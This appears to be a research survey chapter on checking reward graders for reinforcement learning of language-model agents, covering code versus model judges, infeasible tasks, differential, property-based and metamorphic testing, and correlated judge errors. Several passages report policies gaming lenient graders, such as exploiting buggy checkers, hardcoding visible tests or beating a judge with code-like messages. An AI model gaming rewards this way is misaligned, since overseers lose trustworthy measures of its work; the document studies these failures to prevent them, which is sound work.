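A developer could let a model judge overrule rigid code. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in Agent World Model, the pipeline whose generated functions compare a database before and after an agent's work. They trained policies of three sizes with three kinds of grading: a model judging the transcript alone, the generated code deciding alone, and a model deciding after reading both the transcript and the code's report of what had changed.

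The table gives the policies' scores on two outside benchmarks of tool use, BFCLv3 and τ²-bench (first attempts only). The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Policy size | Benchmark | Before training | Model only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8 | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
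| 8 | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14 | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14 | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

Grading with code and a model together gave the best result in every row of the results. Code alone beat a model alone in four of twelve comparisons across all measures and policy sizes, which doesn't support Wang and colleagues' other conclusion, that code alone is better. For the largest policy on τ²-bench, training with either one alone gave a worse result than no training.

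Two of their examples suggest why the combination helps. In one, an agent asked a service to create a routine, and the transcript showed success although the database looked the same afterward. Code that checks for a database change would mark this attempt as failed. In the other, an agent hit an error, created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate. Every later tool call succeeded, so a judge with only the transcript could easily have passed the attempt, but the code showed that the original event had not changed.

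The experiment is indirect evidence about accuracy because it measures the policies, not the graders' error rates. Some of the gap could also come from partial credit, since the combined version gave 0.1 for partly completed tasks and the code-only version gave nothing. Wang and colleagues checked the combined judge for consistency and found that GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of 100 transcripts, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

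### Tasks that nobody can complete

A correct grader still rejects every attempt if the environment makes success impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 model-generated websites with 6,842 tasks. Each task came with a program that checks the site's state to determine whether the task is complete. A bounded search found a sequence of actions that satisfied this check for only 48.6% of the tasks. The rest had faults such as broken links, missing buttons and contradictory records. People who attempted the tasks succeeded 36.9% of the time.

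Automatic checks of links and database structure raised the feasible share only to 53.2%, because a site can have working links and still lack a step that the task needs. Adding several model-based checkers and a repair loop raised the feasible share to 94.8% and human success to 91.4%. A small policy trained on the repaired sites reached a 58.7% success rate, compared with 38.5% when the researchers left out the checker for impossible tasks.

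In Wang and colleagues' sample of 100 environments, one model judge estimated that bugs blocked 14.0% of tasks and another estimated 11.5%, so half is not typical of all pipelines. A feasible task can still have a bad grader, because a check that is too loose passes the search more easily than a correct one.

### Why some graders are too strict and others too lenient

Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who wrote it. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A model judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based grader rejects correct answers that aren't in the form it requires. The judge allows more variation in form, which also leads it to accept wrong answers.

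Test suites reject valid programs and accept invalid ones for different reasons. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) uses the true-positive rate to measure whether the tests are correct, and the true-negative rate mainly to measure whether they cover enough. One suite can make both errors. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that must sort a list without modifying the original. A test that requires one order for items with equal keys rejects valid programs. If it also doesn't check the original list, it accepts programs that modify it.

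In one VerifierBench task, the agent must change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. Three models wrote graders for this task that erred in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's grader could not parse the profile and rejected all six correct solutions. Claude Opus 4.8's grader accepted all six, but it barely checked the name and email and also accepted 12 of the 18 wrong solutions. Kimi K3's grader checked those fields and accepted all six correct solutions and two wrong ones.

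It matters who writes the tests, because writers start from different information. Developers usually write a project's tests to confirm their own fix, without considering the wrong patches a policy might submit. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of repair tasks that uses such tests. Models looked for wrong patches that passed the tests, and their counterexamples led to 493 new tests on 143 tasks. Two people reviewed 15 of the patches the models had judged wrong, and one agreed about 10 of them and the other about 12.

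A model that writes a grader from the instruction alone has to guess what correct solutions look like, and it tends to make its guess a requirement. The same tendency appears in an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Model-written tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes one for a Scala bug fix that only searched the source code for certain text. The pipeline rejected the test because a patch could contain the text and still be wrong.

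Filtering also changes which grading errors affect training. Checking graders against a reference solution would remove the 76 GPT-6 Astra graders that accepted nothing. By our calculation from the published averages, the remaining 146 accept about 97% of correct solutions. They also accept roughly 11% of attacks, compared with 7.3% for the full set, because the discarded graders had stopped nearly every attack. The graders used in training may therefore be too lenient more often than too strict, even if most of the graders that models write are too strict.

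### Fixed cases and a changing policy

VerifierBench tests graders against a small number of attacks that people chose in advance. The patch tasks have 94 attacks in total, two per task, so an attack acceptance rate of 0.0% there means only that the graders rejected those two attacks on each task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* likewise warns that its false-positive rate of zero holds only for the outputs that the researchers generated. By contrast, the policy that beat Gaia2's judge with code-like messages found that attack through training.

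The benchmark also counts every accepted error equally, but a policy is more likely to learn the errors that are easier than doing the task. Claude Opus 4.8's profile grader accepted two thirds of the wrong solutions, but a policy gains little by changing the location correctly and also damaging the email address. A single false positive that works on nearly every task, like the direct jump in the route example, would be more dangerous.

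The rate of false rejections also changes during training. Under the banking grader, a policy would earn more by never looking up past disputes. As it stopped looking them up, the measured rate would fall, but the grader would be as wrong as before and the policy would have lost a legitimate way of working. The rate could instead rise as a policy starts to solve harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. They suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but they found no study that measures this directly during reinforcement learning.

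## Comparing a grader with a second source of truth

VerifierBench could score each grader because the correct verdict on every hidden case was already known. A developer with a newly generated grader usually has no such list. To test the grader, the developer needs correct verdicts for a range of outputs, but the grader was written to supply those verdicts.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide the right verdict. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to 1978. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described some programs as non-testable because people write them to find an answer that nobody has, and checking the output would require that answer.

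Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for an oracle. Let G(a) be true if behaviour a is correct, and D(a) be true if the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), and complete if G(a) implies D(a). A grader is an oracle for the policy's outputs, so a false positive makes it unsound and a false negative makes it incomplete. To find either error, the tester needs a second oracle to stand in for G, and that oracle may also be unsound or incomplete.

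### Four kinds of oracle for reward code

A specified oracle judges behaviour against a formal specification. The route puzzle has such an oracle because the table of edges and the rule that the cheapest legal route wins determine the correct answer in every case. The request for a trip from Hangzhou lacks one because it doesn't say which spending rule applies to a hotel at exactly 500 yuan. A formal specification can also describe the wrong problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

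A derived oracle comes from some other artefact, such as documentation, a second implementation or an earlier version of the same program. Metamorphic relations, like the renaming of trains, are also derived oracles. The earlier version is the easiest to use. After every edit to a grader, the developer can run the old and new versions on stored rollouts and look at each verdict that changed. This catches new mistakes, but it relies on the old version's verdicts being correct.

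An implicit oracle catches faults that are obvious without any knowledge of the task. For a grader, these include a crash, an endless loop, a score outside the permitted range, and two different scores for the same output. These checks apply to every grader and take almost no effort, but they miss the direct jump from A to D because the grader runs normally and gives it a score of 1 every time.

Finally, a person can read the task and judge the output. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information, because people know informal expectations that nobody wrote down. But people make mistakes, and the two reviewers of the SWE-Gym patches did not fully agree. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more modestly, as a tool that helps a tester decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision.

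The chain of checks ends with human judgement, but few projects can pay a person to judge every output. Most rely instead on something that people have checked once and then trust, such as a set of labelled cases or a well-tested reference program. A tester can also take a correct solution and break one requirement, which produces an output whose correct verdict is already known. All of these methods cover only the cases somebody thought of. Comparing two programs doesn't require known verdicts, so a tester can try millions of inputs and have people judge only the few that look suspicious.

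### Differential testing

McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, describes how engineers at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers this way. A compiler has an oracle problem of its own, because nobody can work out by hand what thousands of random programs should print. The procedure had five steps:

1. Choose two or more compilers that should behave alike.
2. Generate test programs at seven levels of quality. The lowest level is random characters, and higher levels add correct syntax, correct types and standard-conforming behaviour. Make further tests by adding or deleting a character or word.
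3. Run each test on every compiler, discard it if the results match, and sort the rest into crashes, endless loops, abnormal endings and differing outputs.
4. Shorten each remaining test. The engineers' tool tried 23 kinds of cut, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept a cut if the problem persisted. It typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations.
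5. Have a person decide whether the short test exposes a fault worth reporting.

The levels matter because poor inputs test little of the code. A compiler rejects random characters before most of its code has run. A maths grader rejects random text when it finds no final answer, so its comparison code never runs. Useful inputs for a grader have the right format and a plausible but wrong answer, and the best come from models attempting the task.

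A disagreement doesn't always indicate a bug. The C standard leaves some behaviour to the compiler's author, so the same program may print different results under two correct compilers. The engineers therefore rebuilt each suspicious program with checks for violations of the standard and discarded the test if a check failed. With reward code, this kind of disagreement can expose an ambiguous request. If one grader allows the hotel at exactly 500 yuan and another does not, both may be fair readings of the request, and the task's author should reword the request.

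A disagreement also doesn't show which program is at fault. Most of the bugs McKeeman's team found were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's. A developer who assumes that the second grader is right will sometimes change the first one when it was already correct.

### A second route grader

The earlier route grader added up edge costs and treated a missing edge as free. A second grader can work from the other direction, by listing every legal route and accepting the cheapest:

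```python
EDGES = {"A": {"B": 2, "C": 4}, "B": {"D": 3}, "C": {"D": 2}}

def routes(node):                     # every legal way from node to D
    if node == "D":
        return {"D": 0}
    return {node + rest: cost + more
            for nxt, cost in EDGES[node].items()
            for rest, more in routes(nxt).items()}

def grade2(route):
    legal = routes("A")               # {"ABD": 5, "ACD": 6}
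    return 1 if legal.get(route) == min(legal.values()) else 0
```

This program never looks up an edge that doesn't exist, so it has no need for a default cost. On the five routes from A to D, the two graders give these scores:

| Route | First grader | Second grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 1 | 1 | agree |
| ACD | 0 | 0 | agree |
| ACBD | 0 | 0 | agree |
| AD | 1 | 0 | disagree |
| ABCD | 1 | 0 | disagree |

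A reviewer has two routes to look at and can see at once that neither exists in the graph. A tool that shortens routes by deleting one letter at a time would not reduce them to a single case. Deleting B or C from ABCD gives ACD or ABD, on which the graders agree, so the tool would keep both routes and the reviewer would see the same bug twice.

Now suppose the same model writes the second grader and again uses a default of 0 for missing costs. The new program tries every ordering of the nodes between A and D, adds up the costs, and accepts any route that costs at most 5. It looks quite different from the first grader, but both programs accept ABD, AD and ABCD and reject the other two routes. Two of these five shared verdicts are wrong.

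Comparing two graders can still expose a mistake they share if it affects their verdicts differently. If the second grader computes the minimum itself, instead of using the known figure of 5, it wrongly gets a minimum of 0, for AD, and accepts only AD. It then rejects the reference solution, which the first grader accepts.

### Fuzzing paired graders

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies differential testing to reward code. It pairs graders that contain deliberate bugs with stricter versions of the same graders. The graders check simple arithmetic, tool calls written in JSON (a text format for structured data) and small Python functions. The bugs are mistakes a hurried programmer might make. The buggy maths grader accepts the first number it finds anywhere in a response, the JSON grader checks only that the required keys exist, and the code grader accepts a program that prints the expected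 text instead of returning it.

A generator then produces outputs by category, such as contradictory final answers, duplicate keys or functions that hardcode the visible tests. Each output has a label, right or wrong, that follows from how the generator made it. Both graders score every output, and the cases that the buggy one accepts and the strict one rejects point to possible exploits. The whole experiment runs on an ordinary computer without training a language model. The table gives averages over ten runs:

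| Task | Wrong outputs per run | Correct outputs per run | Wrong outputs accepted, buggy grader | Wrong outputs accepted, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 80 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 55.7% | 0% |

The study also turned each buggy grader into the strict one by adding a check at a time:

| Task | False-positive rate after each added check |
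|---|---|
| Arithmetic | first number found 83.3%; marked final answer required 23.3%; contradictions rejected 23.3%; tight numeric comparison 0% |
| Tool calls | required keys only 87.4%; tool name 74.8%; argument values 37.4%; no extra keys 24.8%; no duplicate keys 12.4%; nothing around the JSON object 0% |
| Code | printed text accepted 55%; return value required 26%; hidden tests 0%; function name 0%; time limit 0% |

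The largest gains came from requiring a marked answer, checking argument values, and refusing printed text. Three of the checks removed nothing, but they may still be useful. The steps are cumulative, so the figure for each check counts only cases that earlier checks let through, and a different order could give different figures.

The rates also depend on which test cases the generator produces. It makes eight kinds of faulty tool call, and the successive checks remove about 63, 187, 63, 62 and 62 of the 500 cases. The second number is close to three eighths of the total, and each of the others is close to one eighth. The kinds were apparently about equally common, and seven of the eight got past the buggy grader. A different mix of cases would therefore have given a false-positive rate other than 87% for the same bug.

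Two further experiments used the buggy graders as rewards. One repeatedly kept and altered the answer templates that scored well. The other was a very small form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable preference per template. In arithmetic, the learner reached an average reward of 0.972, but the strict grader accepted only 16.9% of its outputs. When the strict grader supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.906 and the acceptance rate was 90.6%. A search that used only the scores found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 arithmetic trials and all 100 tool-call trials. The search drew from a fixed pool of templates, though, and a language model has a far larger space to search for the same exploit.

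### Planted bugs and a proxy for the truth

A comparison that finds planted bugs may do worse on bugs that nobody planted. In this study, one designer created the bugs, the test cases and the strict graders, and knew which mistakes the cases had to trigger. The strict graders' perfect record is therefore close to guaranteed. It is even weaker evidence for tool calls and code, because the main test included no correct outputs for them and so could not detect a grader that rejects everything. In a separate test of 20 programs, the strict code grader accepted the four correct ones and rejected the other 16.

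*Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes the strict grader as "an operational proxy" for correctness. The consequences show when the study replays its cases on three open-source checkers that it did not write:

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Outputs it could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
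| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none tested | 0 of 80 |

All ten outputs counted as wrongly accepted by math-verify contain the right value in a sentence but lack the marker for a final answer. If the task's instructions require the marker, math-verify is too lenient; otherwise, the strict grader is too strict. The comparison shows that the two programs differ, but only the task's author can say which behaviour is right. The jsonschema checker accepted no faulty tool calls because it could not parse any of the 80 strings, so its perfect score does not show how it treats a tool call that it can parse.

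Graders already in use provide better evidence. The two configurations of a single maths library that disagreed on about half of the equivalent answers had no planted bugs. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 responses that graders had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected notation, format or language. A second check of the rejected answers would therefore have found many correct ones. In another study they cite, most of the outputs on which graders disagreed were wrong, which suggests that the more lenient grader is often wrong when graders disagree.

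In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) compared AppWorld's shipped graders with the counters that AppWorld keeps of changes to each database table. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One task, for example, asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich took correct runs on 48 tasks and repeated the last action that writes data in each. AppWorld's tests passed 39 of the 48 altered runs. In six of those 39, the counters showed that the repeat had added something, such as a second payment request to the same person.

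For the other 33, the counters had not moved. The repeat had probably done nothing, but the counters record only the number of changes, not the values written, so Abrich listed these passes as unconfirmed. The six confirmed cases show that a narrow second source can find real bugs in a carefully built grader, but they are few and come from hand-written edits, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake. A row counter could never grade the task, but it uses different evidence than the tests do, so it is unlikely to repeat their mistakes.

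Two graders that use the same incomplete answer key will reject the same correct answers, however different their code is. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, but had been rejected because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparison failed.

### Programs that fail together

The main objection to comparing programs is that they can share mistakes, and it predates language models. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The method is only as reliable as promised if the versions fail independently. Some engineers relied on the same assumption in testing and treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

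Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. To decide which outputs were correct, they relied on a 28th version, the "gold program", which had already been through several million tests and a detailed human review.

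If version i fails with probability p_i and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i ∏_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

For a million inputs this gives about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The joint failures did not come from careless work, since 23 of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs.

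Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different result in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson attribute the errors to gaps in knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier project. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. They limited their own conclusion to this one program and did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

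Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one version from the original specification. Forty-eight versions passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

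The most common mistake was again geometrical. Two launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a smaller circle will contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a geometrical error that the models share. They did find two other conditions ambiguous about how to compare angles.

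Changing the language or the agent did little to stop versions from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both versions had failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents, and 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent.

Voting still helped by removing failures that occurred in only one version, but it didn't remove those that versions shared. Single versions failed on 387 inputs on average, and majorities of three failed on 131. But one version accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and any two sound versions can outvote it. That worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst trio failed on 419.

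The value of differential testing depends on how often a second version shares the first one's fault. Judging by the published failure counts, roughly 18 of the 48 versions contained the circle mistake. If a developer's program has that fault and the second version is drawn at random from the others, the chance that the second has it too is about 36%. In the remaining 64% of cases, the comparison reveals the fault as soon as the test inputs include one of the few hundred in a million that trigger it. A second program is well worth having, but agreement over a million tests would not rule out a shared fault.

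### Model judges that fail together

When an output is free text, the second source is usually another language model. Studies of judge panels measure how far such models make the same mistakes, using a formula from survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0 all the votes count in full. For any positive ρ, the value can't rise above 1/ρ no matter how many judges join.

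In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer for each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but graders also face disputed cases.

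More capable judges are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave several panels the same 400 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better:

| Panel | Judges | Accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
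| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared more errors than the three Gemini models did. *SynthAVE* (2026), however, found more benefit from changing the model family when it used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. Error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a judge from a new family should therefore help more than adding a new prompt for the same model, but how much more evidently depends on the task and the models.

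The mixed panel has the most independent votes, but its majority is less accurate than that of the three strongest judges. The same trade-off applies when looking for a grader's errors. Suppose a judge with 92% accuracy scores 1,000 pairs and makes 80 mistakes. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a second frontier judge repeats 48 of them. The two judges disagree on about 65 pairs, and 32 of those are mistakes by the first judge. A small open-weight judge, whose errors barely correlate with the first judge's (0.07), would expose about 44 mistakes, but the reviewer would have to read some 350 disagreements to find them, about five times as many.

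### Making the second source more independent

The usual response to these results is to vary how the second grader is produced, and the evidence favours some kinds of variation over others. Changing the programming language or coding agent made little difference in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Using a different method seems more promising, although no study here tests it directly for graders. Two of Knight and Leveson's programmers overlooked the 180-degree angle, but their algorithms differed in other ways, so one version failed 231 times because of it and the other only 37, all on inputs where the first also failed. The two programs would therefore have disagreed on 194 inputs, enough to expose the misconception their programmers shared. The route graders that treated missing edges as free but found the minimum in different ways gave the same result.

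A developer can ask for such differences explicitly. One grader might check a proposed answer against each rule, while the other solves the task and compares results. For tasks that change a database, one can follow the agent's actions while the other checks only the final state. Gupta and Joshi report an unusually independent second source for mathematics. They trained a policy on its own majority answers, but only when a formal proof in Lean confirmed them. For three models, this worked almost exactly as well as training on the true answers (an average of 35.40 against 35.56 in one case).

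None of this helps if both graders are based on the same misreading of the task. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two formal specifications were written independently and compared before any programming began. A low-effort version for reward code is to have two models, or a model and a person, each list the task's requirements and then compare the lists. An invented rule, such as the ban on editing `__init__.py`, would stand out because it would appear on only one list.

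People then have to review the disagreements, which is practical only if there are few. McKeeman recommends differential testing for software that is already in good shape, because otherwise the reports pile up faster than anyone can deal with them. A pipeline that generates thousands of graders may have to discard a task when its two graders disagree. This requires no human review, but it tends to discard tasks with unusual valid solutions, where a strict grader and a fair one are most likely to differ.

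Reviewing only disagreements misses shared errors, because the graders agree when they make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges are wrong together, and the same approach works for a pair of graders. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen outputs on which both graders agree and finds no wrong verdicts, the rate of shared errors is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to outputs like those sampled, so the developer should draw a fresh sample as training proceeds.

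## Testing a grader against stated properties

A second grader takes effort to write and may repeat the first one's mistakes. A tester can also state a rule that any correct grader must satisfy, then search for an output on which the grader breaks it. One rule covers a class of outputs, and some rules work even when nobody knows the right verdict on any single output.

### Properties, generators and counterexamples

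Property-based testing began with *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool of about 300 lines for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property, a function that returns true or false for any input. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck draws 100 random inputs by default and reports any that make the property false. If the programmer writes the reversal rule with the lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck finds a counterexample almost at once, such as [2] and [−2, 1].

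Random counterexamples are often too large to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, added a step that tries smaller versions of the failing input and keeps those that still fail. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, does this automatically. As MacIver and Donaldson (2020) explain in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, it records the random choices that produced the input, shortens or simplifies that record, and runs the generator again. In their example, a program crashes on unbalanced trees, and the library reduces a failing tree from 25 nodes to seven. The result is usually only a local minimum, so there may be a smaller counterexample that the library's edits cannot reach.

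Rerunning the generator to get simpler answers is useful for testing graders. Suppose a generator makes wrong answers by adding one to the right answer. If a tool instead shortened one of these answers by deleting digits, it might produce the right answer by accident, and the grader would be correct to accept it. Rerunning the generator avoids this problem because the simpler answer is also made by adding one to the right answer, so it is still wrong.

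A counterexample can come from an error in the generator or the property as well as from a bug in the program under test. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors were divided about evenly among the three. A developer should therefore check the property and the generator before editing the grader.

### What the generator can reach

A property test can only find bugs that its inputs trigger. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by drawing random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but 81 of them used a list with at most one item, because short lists are more likely to be sorted. In a larger project, more than 95% of the cases that met a property's condition were trivial. A custom generator reduced this to 20–25%.

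Even a simple generator can have a poor distribution. If it is equally likely to end a list or add an item, half of its lists are empty. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adjusts such probabilities automatically so that inputs are more varied and more often valid. On standard benchmarks, the tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times as fast.

The generator also affects a grader's measured error rate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, which uses Hypothesis for some of its test cases, reworded its cases and counted how often the buggy grader accepted one that the strict grader rejected. The share was 51% for arithmetic, 89% for tool calls and 53% for code. The generator then kept the cases that only the buggy grader had accepted and altered them further. After one round with the same graders, the share was 100% for all three.

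### Relations between verdicts

Metamorphic testing is a way to test programs whose output nobody can easily check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y. In a large graph, it is hard to tell whether the path is the shortest. But if every edge works in both directions, the distance from y to x must equal the distance from x to y. The distance from x to any stop on the path plus the distance from that stop to y must also equal the distance from x to y. A program that breaks either relation has a bug, even if the true distance is unknown. Chen and colleagues derive these new tests from tests that passed, because a program can pass a test and still have an error.

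Let V(x, y) be a grader's verdict on output y for task x. A metamorphic relation specifies how the new verdict must relate to V(x, y) after a change to the task, the output or both.

A renaming test detects different bugs depending on whether the tester also changes the names in the model's answer. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains in their logic puzzles but left the answer unchanged, so answers that were just lists of labels failed. If they had renamed the trains in the answer too, such a list would have passed before and after the renaming, and the test would have checked whether the grader itself depends on particular names.

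### Six properties for a pass-or-fail grader

The properties below suit most graders that return pass or fail. Each has exceptions, so the developer has to check it against the task first.

| Property | Bugs it catches | When not to demand it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs give the same verdict | State left over from an earlier run; uncontrolled randomness; unstable timeouts | The grader draws new hidden tests each time, or samples a model judge on purpose |
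| Empty output fails | A judge that approves blank text; a harness that treats missing results as passes | Doing nothing is correct, because the request is impossible or already met |
| Equivalent rewrites of a correct answer pass | Fragile extraction or comparison | The task prescribes a form, such as a fraction in lowest terms |
| Swapping names leaves the verdict unchanged | Hard-coded names; acceptance of answers that only list labels | The name matters, as with a function that other code calls |
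| Removing a required part makes a correct output fail | A requirement that the grader never checks | The part turns out to be optional or redundant |
| Scores stay within the declared range | Faulty sums; division by zero; missing values | The score has no fixed limits by design |

To test repeatability, Yin and colleagues reset the environment to the same state before each run. Zhang and colleagues require three runs to agree. When a grader is designed to vary, the tester can instead measure how often its verdict on the same output changes.

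Testing a grader on empty output takes almost no effort. Gupta and Joshi report that empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false positives in the experiment where five of ten training runs collapsed. Giving the judge a few blank submissions before training might have exposed the problem.

To test the removal property, Zhang and colleagues delete either the last database-changing action from an agent's run or one added line from a correct patch. The deleted line may be a comment, which would leave the patch correct, so a person reviews every case where the grader's verdict differs from the expected one.

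A developer can require graded scores to follow an order as well as stay within a range. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) give partial credit for working code but want every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. With their weights, a wrong answer scores at most 1.45 points, and a correct answer in the required format scores at least 1.60. A tester could check this ordering by generating random component scores. The ordering applies only to total scores, because Liu and Xie later normalise the rewards separately for each part of the answer.

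No single property catches every faulty grader. A grader that rejects everything, or accepts only the reference solution, violates only the rule on equivalent rewrites. A grader that accepts everything violates only the rules on empty output and missing parts. A grader based on a consistent misreading of the task can satisfy all six properties. For example, the grader that applies the stricter spending rule to a hotel priced at exactly 500 yuan could satisfy them all.

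### An expensive edge in the route puzzle

The route grader treats missing edges as free, and whether a test exposes this bug depends on the relation it checks. A natural first test swaps the names B and C in both the cost table and the route. ABCD becomes ACBD and still costs 4, AD still costs nothing, and all five verdicts stay the same. The grader uses names only to look up costs, so a consistent swap can't expose the bug. Doubling every cost along with the limit of 5 doesn't expose it either, because missing edges still cost zero.

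Adding an edge from A to D at a cost of 100 does expose it. The four existing edges cost 11 in total and already provide a route from A to D, so the new edge cannot be part of the cheapest one. No verdict should change. The test takes a few lines:

```python
def expensive_edge_is_harmless(route, edge):   # edge not yet in COST
    before = grade(route)
    COST[edge] = 100
    after = grade(route)
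    del COST[edge]
    return before == after
```

With "AD" as the new edge, the grader gives these results:

| Route | Cost before | Verdict before | Cost after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ACD | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AD | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| ABCD | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ACBD | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

AD passes before the change and fails after it, so at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. The tester can conclude this without an answer key. The relation doesn't show which verdict is wrong, but the tester can soon trace a computed route cost of 0 to the faulty lookup.

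ABCD reveals the bug only if the tester adds an edge from B to C. ACBD never reveals it, because the route is too expensive with or without its missing edge. The graph has eight missing edges, so a generator that picks one of them and one of the five routes has 40 possible combinations, two of which expose the bug. A hundred random tests would miss both with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A generator that produced only legal routes would test only ABD and ACD and never find the bug. A better generator would pick a route with a missing edge and add that edge, which exposes the bug for two of the three such routes.

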